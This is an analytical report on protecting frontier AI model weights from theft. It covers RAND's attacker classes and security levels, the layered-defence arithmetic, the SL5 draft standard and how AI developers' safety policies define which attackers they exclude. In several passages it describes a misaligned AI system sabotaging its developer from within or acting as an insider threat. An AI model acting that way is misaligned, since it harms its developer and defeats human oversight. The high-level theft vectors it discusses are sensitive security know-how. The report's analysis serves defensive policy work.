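A red team no stronger than OC3 cannot show whether a developer would withstand these attacks, no matter how many times it tries. For example, a security consultancy on a three-month contract has no time to train a spy, get the spy hired and wait for the spy to be promoted to the right team. Most of these attacks also depend on people or physical access, so a team that works only over the network would miss them even if it were highly skilled.

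A developer can still defend against a planted employee by limiting what any one person can copy, and it can test that limit by giving a tester an employee's account. RAND similarly recommends that red-teaming for SL3, the third of its five security levels, include tests of insider threats and an elite outside team with access to the design and code. At SL4, the team should also have experience of dealing with intelligence agencies. Inside access lets testers start from the position that a state would have reached by other means, but they still can't measure how likely a state is to reach it.

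The scores are rounded expert opinions, so the boundary between feasible and infeasible is also rougher than it looks. A backdoor in an access-control product, for example, moves only from 1 at OC3 to 2 at OC4. Experts disagreed widely about side-channel attacks in particular. A developer would be unwise to ignore a method entirely because it scores 1 for the attacker they have in mind.

### The five security levels

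Each of RAND's security levels, SL1 to SL5, corresponds to the attacker class with the same number. The levels are cumulative, so SL3 includes everything in SL1 and SL2.

| Level | What the system should do | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Likely thwart amateur attempts (OC1) | Multifactor login; access logs |
| SL2 | Likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts (OC2) | Weights kept only on servers, never on laptops; mandatory outside security reviews |
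| SL3 | Likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insiders (OC3) | Access to weights only through software that makes copying harder; an insider-threat programme |
| SL4 | Likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions (OC4) | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; confidential computing, which protects data inside a chip while the chip uses it |
| SL5 | Plausibly thwart most top-priority operations by the top institutions (OC5) | Storage on a completely isolated network; supervision of everyone who enters |

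RAND makes weaker claims for the higher security levels. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of the operations in its class. The word "most" matters a great deal at SL4, because RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year. Suppose a developer's defences stop nine out of ten such operations. If ten target that developer and their outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

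RAND first assigned measures to levels using the feasibility scores. It put each measure against a given attack in the lowest level whose attacker class scores above 1 for that attack. For instance, side-channel attacks first score above 1 at OC4, so SL4 includes protection against the simplest attacks that use leaked emissions, and SL5 adds more advanced precautions. RAND then adjusted the lists with the experts to account for how measures work together and the need for backups when some fail.

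Each level is therefore defined by the attacker it should stop and comes with a list of features. As with the IEC 62443 levels for industrial systems, someone had to judge that the features would stop the attacker. RAND calls its lists estimates of the minimum requirements and says they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

RAND studied only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights, so even SL5 does not cover misuse by customers or tampering with a model. Its analysis of state attackers mostly assumes a foreign country that wants to steal the weights secretly. RAND warns that security will be significantly harder for companies whose own country's intelligence services have a history of using state power for operations at home.

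### Two, four and eight layers of defence

RAND's lists include two independent security layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. The idea is that an attacker who breaks one layer still has to break the others. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of getting through any one layer. If the layers are truly independent, the chance of getting through all n is 0.1ⁿ, or 1 in 100 for two layers, 1 in 10,000 for four and 1 in 100 million for eight.

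Now suppose there is also a 1% chance of a shared failure, a single event that opens every layer at once. The attacker's chance becomes 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1ⁿ.

| Layers | Chance of theft if the layers are independent | Chance of theft with a 1% shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| Two (SL3) | 1% | 1.99% |
| Four (SL4) | 0.01% | 1.01% |
| Eight (SL5) | 0.000001% | 1.00% |

Going from four layers to eight makes theft 10,000 times less likely if the layers are independent, but makes almost no difference with the shared failure. In that case, anyone who assumed independence at eight layers would underestimate the risk by a factor of a million.

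Layers could fail together if one administrator can change the settings of every layer, or if several layers rely on the same flawed chip. A thief could also avoid the layers altogether if an engineer leaves a copy of the weights on a less secure server. RAND's experts gave exploiting such extra copies the top score of 5 for both OC4 and OC5. They gave bribing the administrator a 4 for OC4 and a 5 for OC5.

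A stronger attacker is also more likely to get through each layer. If the chance per layer is 50% instead of 10%, the attacker gets through two independent layers a quarter of the time and through eight about once in 256 attempts. This is a good reason to want more layers against OC5. But such an attacker has years to look for an administrator or chip that all eight layers share, so removing shared points of failure is likely to help more than adding a ninth layer.

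### Insiders and crime syndicates in one class

OC3 is the oddest class because it covers both a ten-person criminal group and a lone employee. RAND grouped them because it thought robust defence against either would require a similar investment, although the measures only partly overlap. The SL3 list includes the measures needed for both. The grouping is reasonable for planning a security budget, but it makes the result harder to test or describe.

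A senior researcher starts with access that outside hackers lack and knows where everything is, but may have no idea how to find a zero-day. The feasibility scores don't show this difference, because each one describes the OC3 actor best at that method. Taken together, they describe an attacker with the skills of a crime syndicate and the access of an employee. Such an attacker can exist, because a syndicate can bribe an employee, but many real attackers in the class are weaker.

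The grouping also has no level for a developer that can stop crime syndicates but not its own senior staff. Such a developer's security exceeds SL2 but falls short of SL3. RAND excludes insiders from SL2's threat model, but notes that they are one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. The developer could describe its security more accurately by reporting its defences against outside groups and insiders separately than by choosing either level.

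### What the experts disagreed about

The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, and differed mostly over details on SL3. They disagreed much more about SL4 and SL5. At one extreme, some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, which would mean that a developer would waste a great deal of money on SL4 and SL5. At the other, some claimed that no system could ever significantly hinder OC5. If so, no developer should ever claim SL5.

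When expert feedback conflicted, RAND looked for reasonable compromises, so its upper levels lie between these views, though the middle position isn't necessarily correct. Opinions about what attackers can do also varied more for OC4 and OC5 than for the weaker classes. The scale is therefore least certain for the attackers against whom it is most needed, which is unsurprising because states keep most of their operations secret.

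Experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some said the weights could not be secure unless that number fell to roughly the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND thinks better interfaces can ease the conflict, since a researcher who can run experiments on a model doesn't necessarily need to be able to copy its weights.

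Another heated debate concerned limits on how fast data can leave a system that holds the weights. Supporters thought these limits were extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while opponents thought they were ineffective and would severely harm legitimate use. Both might have a point. Frontier models take up terabytes of storage, and stealing one terabyte over a one-megabit-per-second connection takes about three months, which is longer than an OC2 attacker has but feasible for OC3 and easy for OC5.

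Cutting the limit to ten kilobits per second would raise the time to about 25 years. The connection could still carry roughly 200 words of text a second, which might be enough for a small research group but would be far too little for a public chatbot. Whether a limit is both effective and practical therefore depends on how long the attacker is willing to wait and what the model is used for.

### Extending the scale to research secrets

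In July 2026, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applied the same five attacker classes to protecting the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. These techniques are valuable because a thief with the necessary computing power, data and engineers can use them to build new models. In the language models the paper cites, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

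They drew on 20 experts and listed 44 attack vectors. Most come from the 2024 list, but six are specific to research secrets. These include drawing secrets out of people in conversation, exploiting former employees and looking at someone's screen ("shoulder surfing"). None of these would let a thief steal a terabyte of weights, but some of the most important ideas in AI are short enough to overhear in a conversation.

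The defence also has five levels, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call insight security levels, or ISLs. The main principle is compartmentalisation, dividing information so that few people know all of it. At ISL2, teams informally limit sensitive research to those who need it. ISL3 introduces formal compartments with lists of authorised people, and ISL4 separates the compartments cryptographically. At ISL5, nobody may belong to more than one of the top compartments. ISL5 also includes travel restrictions, a ban on remote work and on-site living quarters.

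A developer can be at one level for its weights and another for its research secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that chooses level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its research secrets. That company could truthfully say it is at "SL4", even though its defences for research secrets are not designed to stop a crime syndicate or a disgruntled employee from taking the recipe for its next model. Any claim that uses these levels should therefore specify what the company is protecting.

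Several methods appeared feasible even for OC1 in this study, including social engineering (tricking people into giving access), exposed passwords and attacks through the software supply chain. In RAND's 2024 table, the corresponding attack through outside code scored only 1 for OC1. The two sets of scores aren't directly comparable, so the difference doesn't show that such attacks have become easier. The newer study concerns a target that is easier to steal, and the researchers converted experts' yes-or-no ratings to a five-point scale.

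The newer study also suggests why experts disagree about defending against states. Some participants from traditional cybersecurity questioned whether advanced physical protection, such as shielding rooms against leaked signals, was necessary or worth the cost. Those from the intelligence community mostly thought it essential against states. They may know of attacks the others have never seen, or they may be used to working in shielded rooms. The first explanation seems at least as likely, which is a reason not to settle the question by counting how many experts hold each view.

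### A draft standard for SL5

RAND's 2024 list for SL5 left much of the engineering undecided. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project founded in March 2025, is trying to fill in the details. It aims for AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The project's page, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, states that current best practice at frontier AI organisations does not reach SL5.

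In March 2026 the task force published a preliminary draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The draft's main adversary is RAND's OC5, which has 1,000 experts and $1 billion. The task force wrote the draft as an addition to NIST's general catalogue of security controls. The web edition (*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, 2026) had 43 controls in ten families when the task force updated it in June.

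The design starts with a network that has no connection to the outside world. Inside it are "weight enclaves", which hold the most sensitive models and run only code that the developer has tested and signed. A physical limit on outgoing data is meant to stop anyone from extracting the weights even if other defences fail. Two people must be present in the protected areas at all times. Each encrypted link between sites has two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one supplier's product is not enough to expose the data.

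Thiergart and colleagues designed the system mainly for a company close to automating AI research. Such a company might earn more from using its best models internally than from selling access to them, which would make it far easier to disconnect those models from the internet. The draft aims to prevent sabotage as well as theft. It treats a misaligned AI model, one that pursues aims its developer did not intend, as another possible insider, but has no measures specific to that threat yet.

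Meeting all 43 controls would not be enough to claim SL5. The draft focuses on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting, and leaves many other necessary controls to later versions. It also lists three large open questions, including whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without the government's help, and whether anyone can reliably detect training data or other inputs that an attacker has designed to corrupt a model. Thiergart and colleagues say current methods cannot reliably detect such inputs when the attacker is sophisticated.

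It is still unclear whether encrypted links between distant sites can withstand attacks by a state. If they can't, large data transfers between weight enclaves would have to be made on encrypted physical media. That might rule out training a model across several sites, or at least require very different training methods. One speculative idea in the draft is to synchronise the sites once a day by carrying storage devices between them.

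### Why SL5 was impossible in 2024 and buildable in 2026

In 2024 RAND wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible". RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) presented a design for SL5 facilities that "can be built today with proven technologies". Two years of progress may have helped, but the two assessments differ mainly because the facilities they cover have to do different things.

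The 2024 study considered everything a frontier developer does with its weights, including training, research, internal use, serving customers over the internet and installing models at other organisations. RAND did not think off-the-shelf products and standard methods could feasibly defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. It said more research and development was needed before developers could serve models in production at SL5.

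The 2026 design is only for inference, which means running an already trained model. It divides the system into strictly separated parts, connects them through data diodes (devices that let data flow only one way) and uses mathematical proofs to check the most important components. Users have to accept limited connectivity, restricted physical access and fixed software, so a research group that changes its code every hour could not work in such a facility. RAND recommends these facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and acknowledges that the restrictions limit their general use.

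*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay by the 2024 study's first author, Nevo, points to the same compromise. Nevo writes that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against top-priority state operations. The essay proposes small pilot facilities for inference but not for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Full-scale facilities would come later and cost tens of billions of dollars. In an emergency, the pilots could also protect models that turn out after training to be too dangerous to let anyone steal.

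An emergency SL5 facility protects a model's weights only from the day they arrive. If a state copied the weights while the developer was training the model at SL3, it would still have them after the move. If the developer keeps another copy elsewhere for research, an attacker could steal that one instead. The claim that "SL5 can be built today" therefore applies only to the facility. To claim SL5 for a model, a developer would also need to have secured its training and every other copy.

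SL5 is also still at the design stage. RAND's next step is for others to begin detailed design and prototyping, so the case for SL5 rests on engineering arguments and mathematical proofs, not on a facility that has survived an attack. Testing such a facility properly would be very difficult because nobody can hire an OC5 red team. Nevo suggests quarterly exercises in which the National Security Agency, US Cyber Command and the CIA attack important AI systems with zero-days, physical intrusion and social engineering. These agencies would probably be the best testers available in the United States, but a quarterly exercise would not reproduce an operation that lasts for years.

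### Security guidance that does not grade attackers

Some new work on AI data centres doesn't use RAND's scale. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026), a think tank's gap analysis, names capable states and sophisticated insiders as its threats, and adds that the threat grows as models become more capable. NIST's draft guidance SP 800-239, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), is less specific. It lists threats such as insiders, tampered hardware, corrupted training data and flaws in the low-level software that starts a server. It mentions state-sponsored attackers, but doesn't match these threats to attackers or specify how strong a defence each one needs.

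The draft covers only the computing environment. It discusses some threats from suppliers and insiders, but leaves the building, the power and cooling systems, the supply chain and the staff to other work. Several attacks that RAND's experts considered feasible only for states, such as getting a spy hired or breaking in by force, fall largely in those areas.

Guo and Tomlinson describe their analysis as groundwork for future guidelines and note that AI data centre security lacks established standards. The public could comment on the draft until 25 September 2026. Until NIST adds an adversary model, a developer could follow every recommendation in the draft, including logging all queries and continuously checking every user and device, without learning whether its data centre would stop an OC2 or an OC4 attacker.

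## What AI developers promise about weight theft, and whom they exclude

Several AI developers publish policies that call for stronger security for more dangerous models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has been unusually specific about which thieves it intends to stop and which it doesn't. Some of its revisions to those lists matter more than they appear to.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary and dates from September 2023. Until February 2026 it used AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that a model had to have once it reached a certain level of capability.

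### The attackers in the ASL-3 standard

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the ASL-3 security standard for models that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, and for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The standard required Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The policy sorted the attackers as follows.

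| Attacker | In scope for ASL-3? |
|---|---|
| Hacktivists | Yes |
| Criminal hackers and organised cybercrime groups | Yes |
| Terrorist organisations | Yes |
| Corporate espionage teams | Yes |
| State-sponsored programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques | Yes |
| Employees with no access to systems that process the weights | Yes |
| Employees who have such access or can request it | No |
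| Insiders whom a state has compromised | No |
| State-sponsored programmes that specifically target Anthropic | No |
| About ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing that can build new attacks from zero-days | No |

Anthropic excluded the targeted state programmes and the ten or so strongest groups because it expected testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. The exclusion therefore depends on what a thief could do with the weights, not on how hard the thief is to stop. A state with its own weapons scientists gains little from a model that is dangerous mainly because it can guide a science graduate. But if the state passes the weights on or loses them to someone else, science graduates could use the model without its safeguards.

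The boundary between the two kinds of state programme is also unclear. Suppose an intelligence service sends Anthropic's engineers phishing emails tailored to them. The operation is out of scope because it targets Anthropic, yet in scope because it uses no novel attack chain. RAND avoids this problem by grading operations on people, time and money.

Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It applied the standard as a precaution, without having established that the model needed it. The company described more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights and early limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. In its activation report, Anthropic conceded that the first version would almost certainly not be perfect. The policy also called for independent checks of the threat model and tests by expert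 red-teamers, though the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" made the final decision. Like the required features in FIPS 140-3, a list of controls does not by itself show that a crime syndicate would fail.

### The footnote of 14 May 2025

Eight days before it activated ASL-3, Anthropic amended the footnote about insiders. The earlier text had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new text excluded every state-compromised insider and every "sophisticated" insider, whoever they work for. Anthropic's update log (2026) describes this as a minor revision.

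The footnote defines a sophisticated insider by access rather than skill, as someone who has persistent access to systems that process model weights or who can request temporary access. A junior engineer with no hacking experience therefore counts as sophisticated if they can request access, while an expert hacker in the marketing department counts as a "basic" insider. The employees who remained in scope were those who would find it hardest to steal the weights.

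After the amendment, ASL-3 fell between RAND's SL2 and SL3, since it was meant to stop crime syndicates but not the employees with the most access. This exclusion was easy to miss because the main text still listed "internal employees" as in scope.

Anthropic explained the change in the policy's changelog. For weapons, it worried about large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and it thought a universal jailbreak was more likely to lead to that than theft. The few employees who could steal the weights would add little to that risk. For automated research, the main danger was an AI system sabotaging the company from within, which doesn't require theft.

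The first reason is plausible if each employee acts alone. It is weaker if a crime syndicate bribes an employee, because the policy covered syndicates but excluded insiders, and had no rule for an attack involving both. The second reason does not account for theft by a rival developer or a state, which could use a stolen research model to speed up its own AI research.

Outsiders cannot tell why Anthropic changed the wording, since it did not have to publish its security audits. Its defences may have met the new wording but not the old one, as the timing might suggest. The company may also have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too costly to keep, or decided that the old wording didn't fit its threat model.

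### Whether a cloud provider's staff are insiders

Anthropic runs Claude in data centres owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all develop competing AI models. In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (Habryka, 2025) that this put the company in breach of its own policy. His argument started from Anthropic's promise to protect against corporate espionage teams, which made no exception for teams at its cloud providers.

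Habryka inferred from Claude's availability across many cloud regions that its weights were on servers in many ordinary data centres. If a senior executive at one of the cloud companies ordered a theft, the company's espionage team would have almost unlimited physical access and could, for example, alter the access logs or redirect a new copy of the model to a different machine. Habryka thought a competent team with that much access could extract the weights without much difficulty.

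Habryka did not think such a theft was likely. The post's discussion includes rough guesses of a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of it, and a 6% chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within a year. But the policy promised protection against a class of attacker, whether or not anyone in that class was planning an attack.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that ASL-3 protections applied in all of the company's deployment environments, including clouds. According to Habryka, Clinton added that the May amendment dealt with the concern. Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, said the amendment put the scenario out of scope. Karnofsky doubted that cloud companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners, and thought the main worry at this level of capability was individuals and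 small terrorist groups.

Habryka objected that nobody would expect "insider" to include another company's staff. Karnofsky cited a definition from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that seemed to support a broader meaning. Both readings were possible because the footnote did not specify whose insiders it referred to, or whether "access" meant permission to use the weights or the ability to reach a machine that holds them. The table shows how much depends on these omissions, assuming that each person is stealing for a rival company's espionage team.

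| Thief | If insiders are only Anthropic's staff | If insiders are people with permission to use the weights | If insiders are people who can reach the machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic accountant with no access | In scope | In scope | In scope |
| Anthropic researcher with permission to use the weights | Out | Out | Out |
| Cloud engineer with permission to use the weights | In scope | Out | Out |
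| Cloud technician who can only reach the servers | In scope | In scope | Out |

Habryka estimated that the broad definition covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, while the readers Habryka had asked expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky replied that Anthropic's own people would outnumber the outsiders who met the definition, and did not think thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights. Karnofsky later said that cloud staff who can reach the machines but lack that authorisation were in scope, and believed Anthropic was highly protected against them. That is the middle reading in the table, but the footnote refers to access to "systems that process model weights" and doesn't mention authorisation.

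On the wording alone, Habryka has the better case. The footnote was attached to "internal employees", which most people would take to mean Anthropic's own. The policy also required Anthropic to document how models would meet the standard in a partner's environment. This suggests that the standard covered clouds, but it doesn't settle whether the partner's staff count as attackers.

Whether Anthropic was actually in breach is harder to judge, because it depends on what cloud staff can do. Amazon designed its Nitro servers so that none of its employees can read a customer's data, and a review by the security firm NCC Group found no gaps in that claim. This is good evidence that a lone technician could not read the data, but weaker evidence that a team could not if it had Amazon's backing and could take the hardware apart.

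Habryka suggested that Anthropic openly exempt major cloud providers, replace the word "insider", or at least define it. Any of these changes would have made the written promise narrower than most readers had assumed, without weakening security.

### The attackers in the 2026 policy

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped the list of attackers. It now considers lists of required controls too rigid for future models, and prefers to describe the argument a developer should be able to make and the attackers that argument should address. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, lists what the company plans to do in one column and what it recommends to the whole industry in another.

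| Capability threshold | Attackers in the industry recommendation | Weight security in the industry recommendation | Anthropic's own plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and relatively small teams | Precautions against opportunistic theft | Keep or improve its ASL-3 protections |
| Replacing scarce experts in making new chemical or biological weapons | Well-resourced, well-staffed groups | Probably near RAND SL4 | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses; share warning signs with policymakers |
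| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | The AI system itself | None specified | Report on the models' behaviour, monitoring and risk |
| Automating or dramatically accelerating research | Users backed by top-tier states; insiders with the most access, including the chief executive; the AI system itself | Probably near RAND SL4 | Complete ambitious security research projects; log and analyse all critical AI development |

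The attackers in the last row are far stronger than those in ASL-3. An employee who could merely request access to the weights was out of scope in 2025. For a model that automates research, Anthropic now recommends that developers be able to withstand a malicious chief executive. (The text refers to "employees and other insiders" and still doesn't specify whether a cloud provider's staff are among them.)

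But these are recommendations, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them unilaterally. Its own security plan for the last row is to fund and complete "moonshot" research into protection against the world's best-resourced attackers. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that it had launched these projects. The plan is a promise about effort, since a developer could complete every project on time and still be unable to keep a state out. The policy also describes the goals in its separate safety roadmap as public targets, not hard commitments.

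In the first row, the industry recommendation mentions only opportunistic theft, which is less than Anthropic promises under ASL-3, where it aims to stop organised crime. Anthropic plans to keep ASL-3, but readers have to go back to the 2025 policy and its footnote to find out which attackers it covers.

The recommendations also depend on which attackers have joined a credible safety regime. Security should be strong enough to stop the strongest plausible attacker outside such a regime, and members would not count as threats to each other's weights. If China and the United States both joined, developers might exclude the two countries' agencies from the adversary model. That would lower the cost of security, but developers would then be relying on someone's ability to detect cheating.

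### Whether SL4 is enough against top-tier states

For automated research, Anthropic recommends a strong argument that nobody, including users backed by top-tier states, will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by stealing the weights. It expects this to require security roughly in line with SL4. But RAND intended SL4 to defend against states' standard operations, and reserved SL5 for their top-priority ones.

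A model that can do the work of a top research team would be an obvious target for a top-priority operation. The SL5 Task Force's draft standard is mainly for companies close to having such a model. If the task force is right about what states would do, a developer at SL4 could meet Anthropic's suggested security level and still be unable to make the argument that level is supposed to support.

Anthropic may have chosen SL4 because stronger security looked impractical when it wrote the policy. In 2024, RAND had ruled out SL5 for the time being, and its later SL5 design does not cover training. The word "roughly" and the reference to the strongest plausible attacker also allow for stronger security than SL4. Still, a developer that relied on SL4 would need to explain why states would not make the model a top-priority target.

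### The threshold Anthropic says it has met

Anthropic counts the automated research threshold as met in either of two cases. In the first, its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. In the second, the company can "observe or expect" a doubling of the rate of AI progress, compared with both the rate it would have expected and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without much help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling and that the trend will lead to even faster progress.

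In an amended securities filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Three months earlier, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company had reported that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast.

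Anthropic's 2025 policy had a similar threshold, for models that could dramatically accelerate AI progress, and crossing it required at least an ASL-4 security standard that would protect the weights against state-level adversaries. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company had also committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. Under version 3.4, crossing the corresponding threshold leads to research projects, better logging and a recommended security level near SL4 that the company does not promise to meet.

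Anthropic would still delay development in some circumstances. If it has a model past the threshold, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it commits to wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It makes a similar commitment if all its relevant competitors can make such an argument. The first condition will be hard to meet because developers keep their best models secret, so clear evidence of a lead will be rare. The second fails if even one relevant competitor has weak security.

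In May 2026, Anthropic also changed its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons from AI that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. It said it made the change to track more closely the threat it was concerned about. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said in its August risk report that its models might provide significant uplift to these attackers but did not meet the new threshold. Because the SL4 recommendation starts at this threshold, the new wording may have postponed it.

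In its August report, Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned AI in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). These incidents matter for weight security because an AI system with broad access inside a company is in a similar position to an employee. At the time, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body that Anthropic created, had not used its new power to demand an outside audit of the risk reports. Anthropic aims to publish these reports every three to six months. In the next one, Anthropic should state whether it believes it meets the industry recommendation for the threshold it has now crossed.

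### What the delay announced in November was for

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed the first stage of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to protect its weights better and to improve the model's alignment. Amodei said no specific incident had prompted the decision, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

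It makes sense to improve security before training, because a thief can copy a model that is only partly trained. On the same principle, the 2025 policy required Anthropic to pause training if a new model matched one that needed ASL-3 security and that security was not yet in place.

The stated aim does not specify an attacker, so no one can use it to judge in January whether the delay has worked. Amodei said the company could wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress, which leaves the decision to Anthropic. Six weeks might be enough to finish measures already under way, but it is probably too short to reach a new security level. Even after years of preparation, the SL5 Task Force's target for switching to SL5 is six months.

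Two other delays concerned different safeguards. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models to improve its misuse filters, and had limited employees' use of one model while it strengthened monitoring and controls. Better filters on a public service would not stop anyone from stealing the weights.

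### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind used RAND's levels directly in the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It recommended security at roughly SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that substantially accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that can fully automate it.

Google DeepMind's levels are lower than Anthropic's in two areas. For help with weapons, SL2 should stop most opportunistic professionals, whereas ASL-3 also aims to stop organised crime. For accelerated research, Google DeepMind recommended SL3, while Anthropic recommends something near SL4. Google DeepMind also presented its levels as recommendations for the whole field, because one developer's security does much less good if others don't match it. Anthropic adopted similar reasoning a few months later.

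OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 had two main grades of capability, High and Critical. A model graded High needed security controls that met a High standard, such as access management and layered defences. OpenAI had not yet worked out a Critical standard, and promised to halt development of any model that reached the Critical grade until it had done so. Unlike RAND, OpenAI did not grade security by type of attacker, so a reader could not tell whether a High model was supposed to be safe from a crime syndicate or a state. OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, but only after confirming that the risks had changed and publicly announcing the adjustment.

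Either company may have changed these terms since. In their 2025 form, neither framework contained an unconditional promise to stop a state's highest-priority operation.

### Whether one company should promise to stop states

Anthropic argues against a unilateral promise because the danger to the world depends on every developer. If one company pauses to build stronger defences while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the company that paused can no longer do safety research on the best models. The security measures are also expensive, and the strictest ones that RAND describes, such as fixed software and tight limits on outgoing data, could slow research.

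The chance that a state steals a capable model can depend heavily on how well rival developers protect theirs. Suppose four developers have equally capable models and a state has a 50% chance of stealing each one in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the state has about a 94% chance of stealing at least one (1 − 0.5⁴). If one developer cuts its own risk to 5%, that chance falls only to about 88%. If all four do so, it falls to about 19%.

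The result changes if one developer is well ahead, because the other developers' models are no substitute. If the leader cuts its own risk of theft from 50% to 5%, the chance that the state gets the best model falls by the same amount. The case for a unilateral promise is therefore strongest for a company's most advanced unreleased models, which are also the models outsiders know least about.

A stolen copy can also be more dangerous than a rival's equally capable model, because the thief can run it without the filters and account monitoring that the rival may have in place. This does not apply if the rival publishes its weights, since anyone can then run the rival's model without those safeguards.

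Amodei's reasons for continuing to build AI make weight security more important. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects a halt to AI development partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". If such a state can copy Anthropic's weights, it gains every advance Anthropic makes, though it still needs the computing power to run the model. A company that makes this argument has a stronger reason than most to show that it can prevent such a state from obtaining its models.

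Others objected to how Anthropic withdrew its promise. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic recalled years of conversations in which Anthropic employees had never described the policy as depending on what other companies did. The critic argued that Anthropic could have written that condition down if it had intended it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complains that under the new version Anthropic promises to make a good argument but decides for itself what counts as one, so it can always satisfy the requirement if it wants to badly enough.

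Habryka had criticised Anthropic for falling short of its old policy but did not want the policy back. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Habryka called the policy "obviously unworkable" and said the company should never have published it. Williams and Freund think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave commitments in place that it will not honour, but they worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

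Anthropic was probably right to withdraw its unconditional promise, because a promise that a company cannot keep gives outsiders false confidence. It could still have published a narrower promise, such as one that named the strongest attacker it believes it can stop today and a date by which it expects to stop the next, stronger one. Such deadlines can work without a threat to pause. Anthropic credits its earlier policy with forcing it to do difficult work.

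Amodei now wants the government to impose part of the old rule on everyone by blocking the training or deployment of models past certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. This would answer the objection about rivals when those rivals are subject to the law, but it would not bind a foreign state's own developers. Legislators would also still have to decide which attackers the improved security must stop.

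## What EU and US law asks developers to say about attackers

The European Union, California and New York have all passed laws that affect how large AI developers protect model weights. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice must name the attackers they intend to stop, while the two states ask developers only to describe their security practices.

### The Security Goal in the EU code

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, places extra duties on the developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. Independent experts wrote a code of practice to help companies comply, and the European Commission (2025) published it in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter requires companies that sign it to set a "Security Goal", which must name the attackers their defences are meant to stop (Measure 6.1).

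The goal must cover "non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors". Under the code's glossary, such a list is a minimum. When deciding which attackers to expect, the company must consider what its models can do now and what they are likely to be able to do later.

Measure 6.1 doesn't mention state attackers. Intelligence services are the obvious candidates for "other expected threat actors", but the company decides whether they count as expected.

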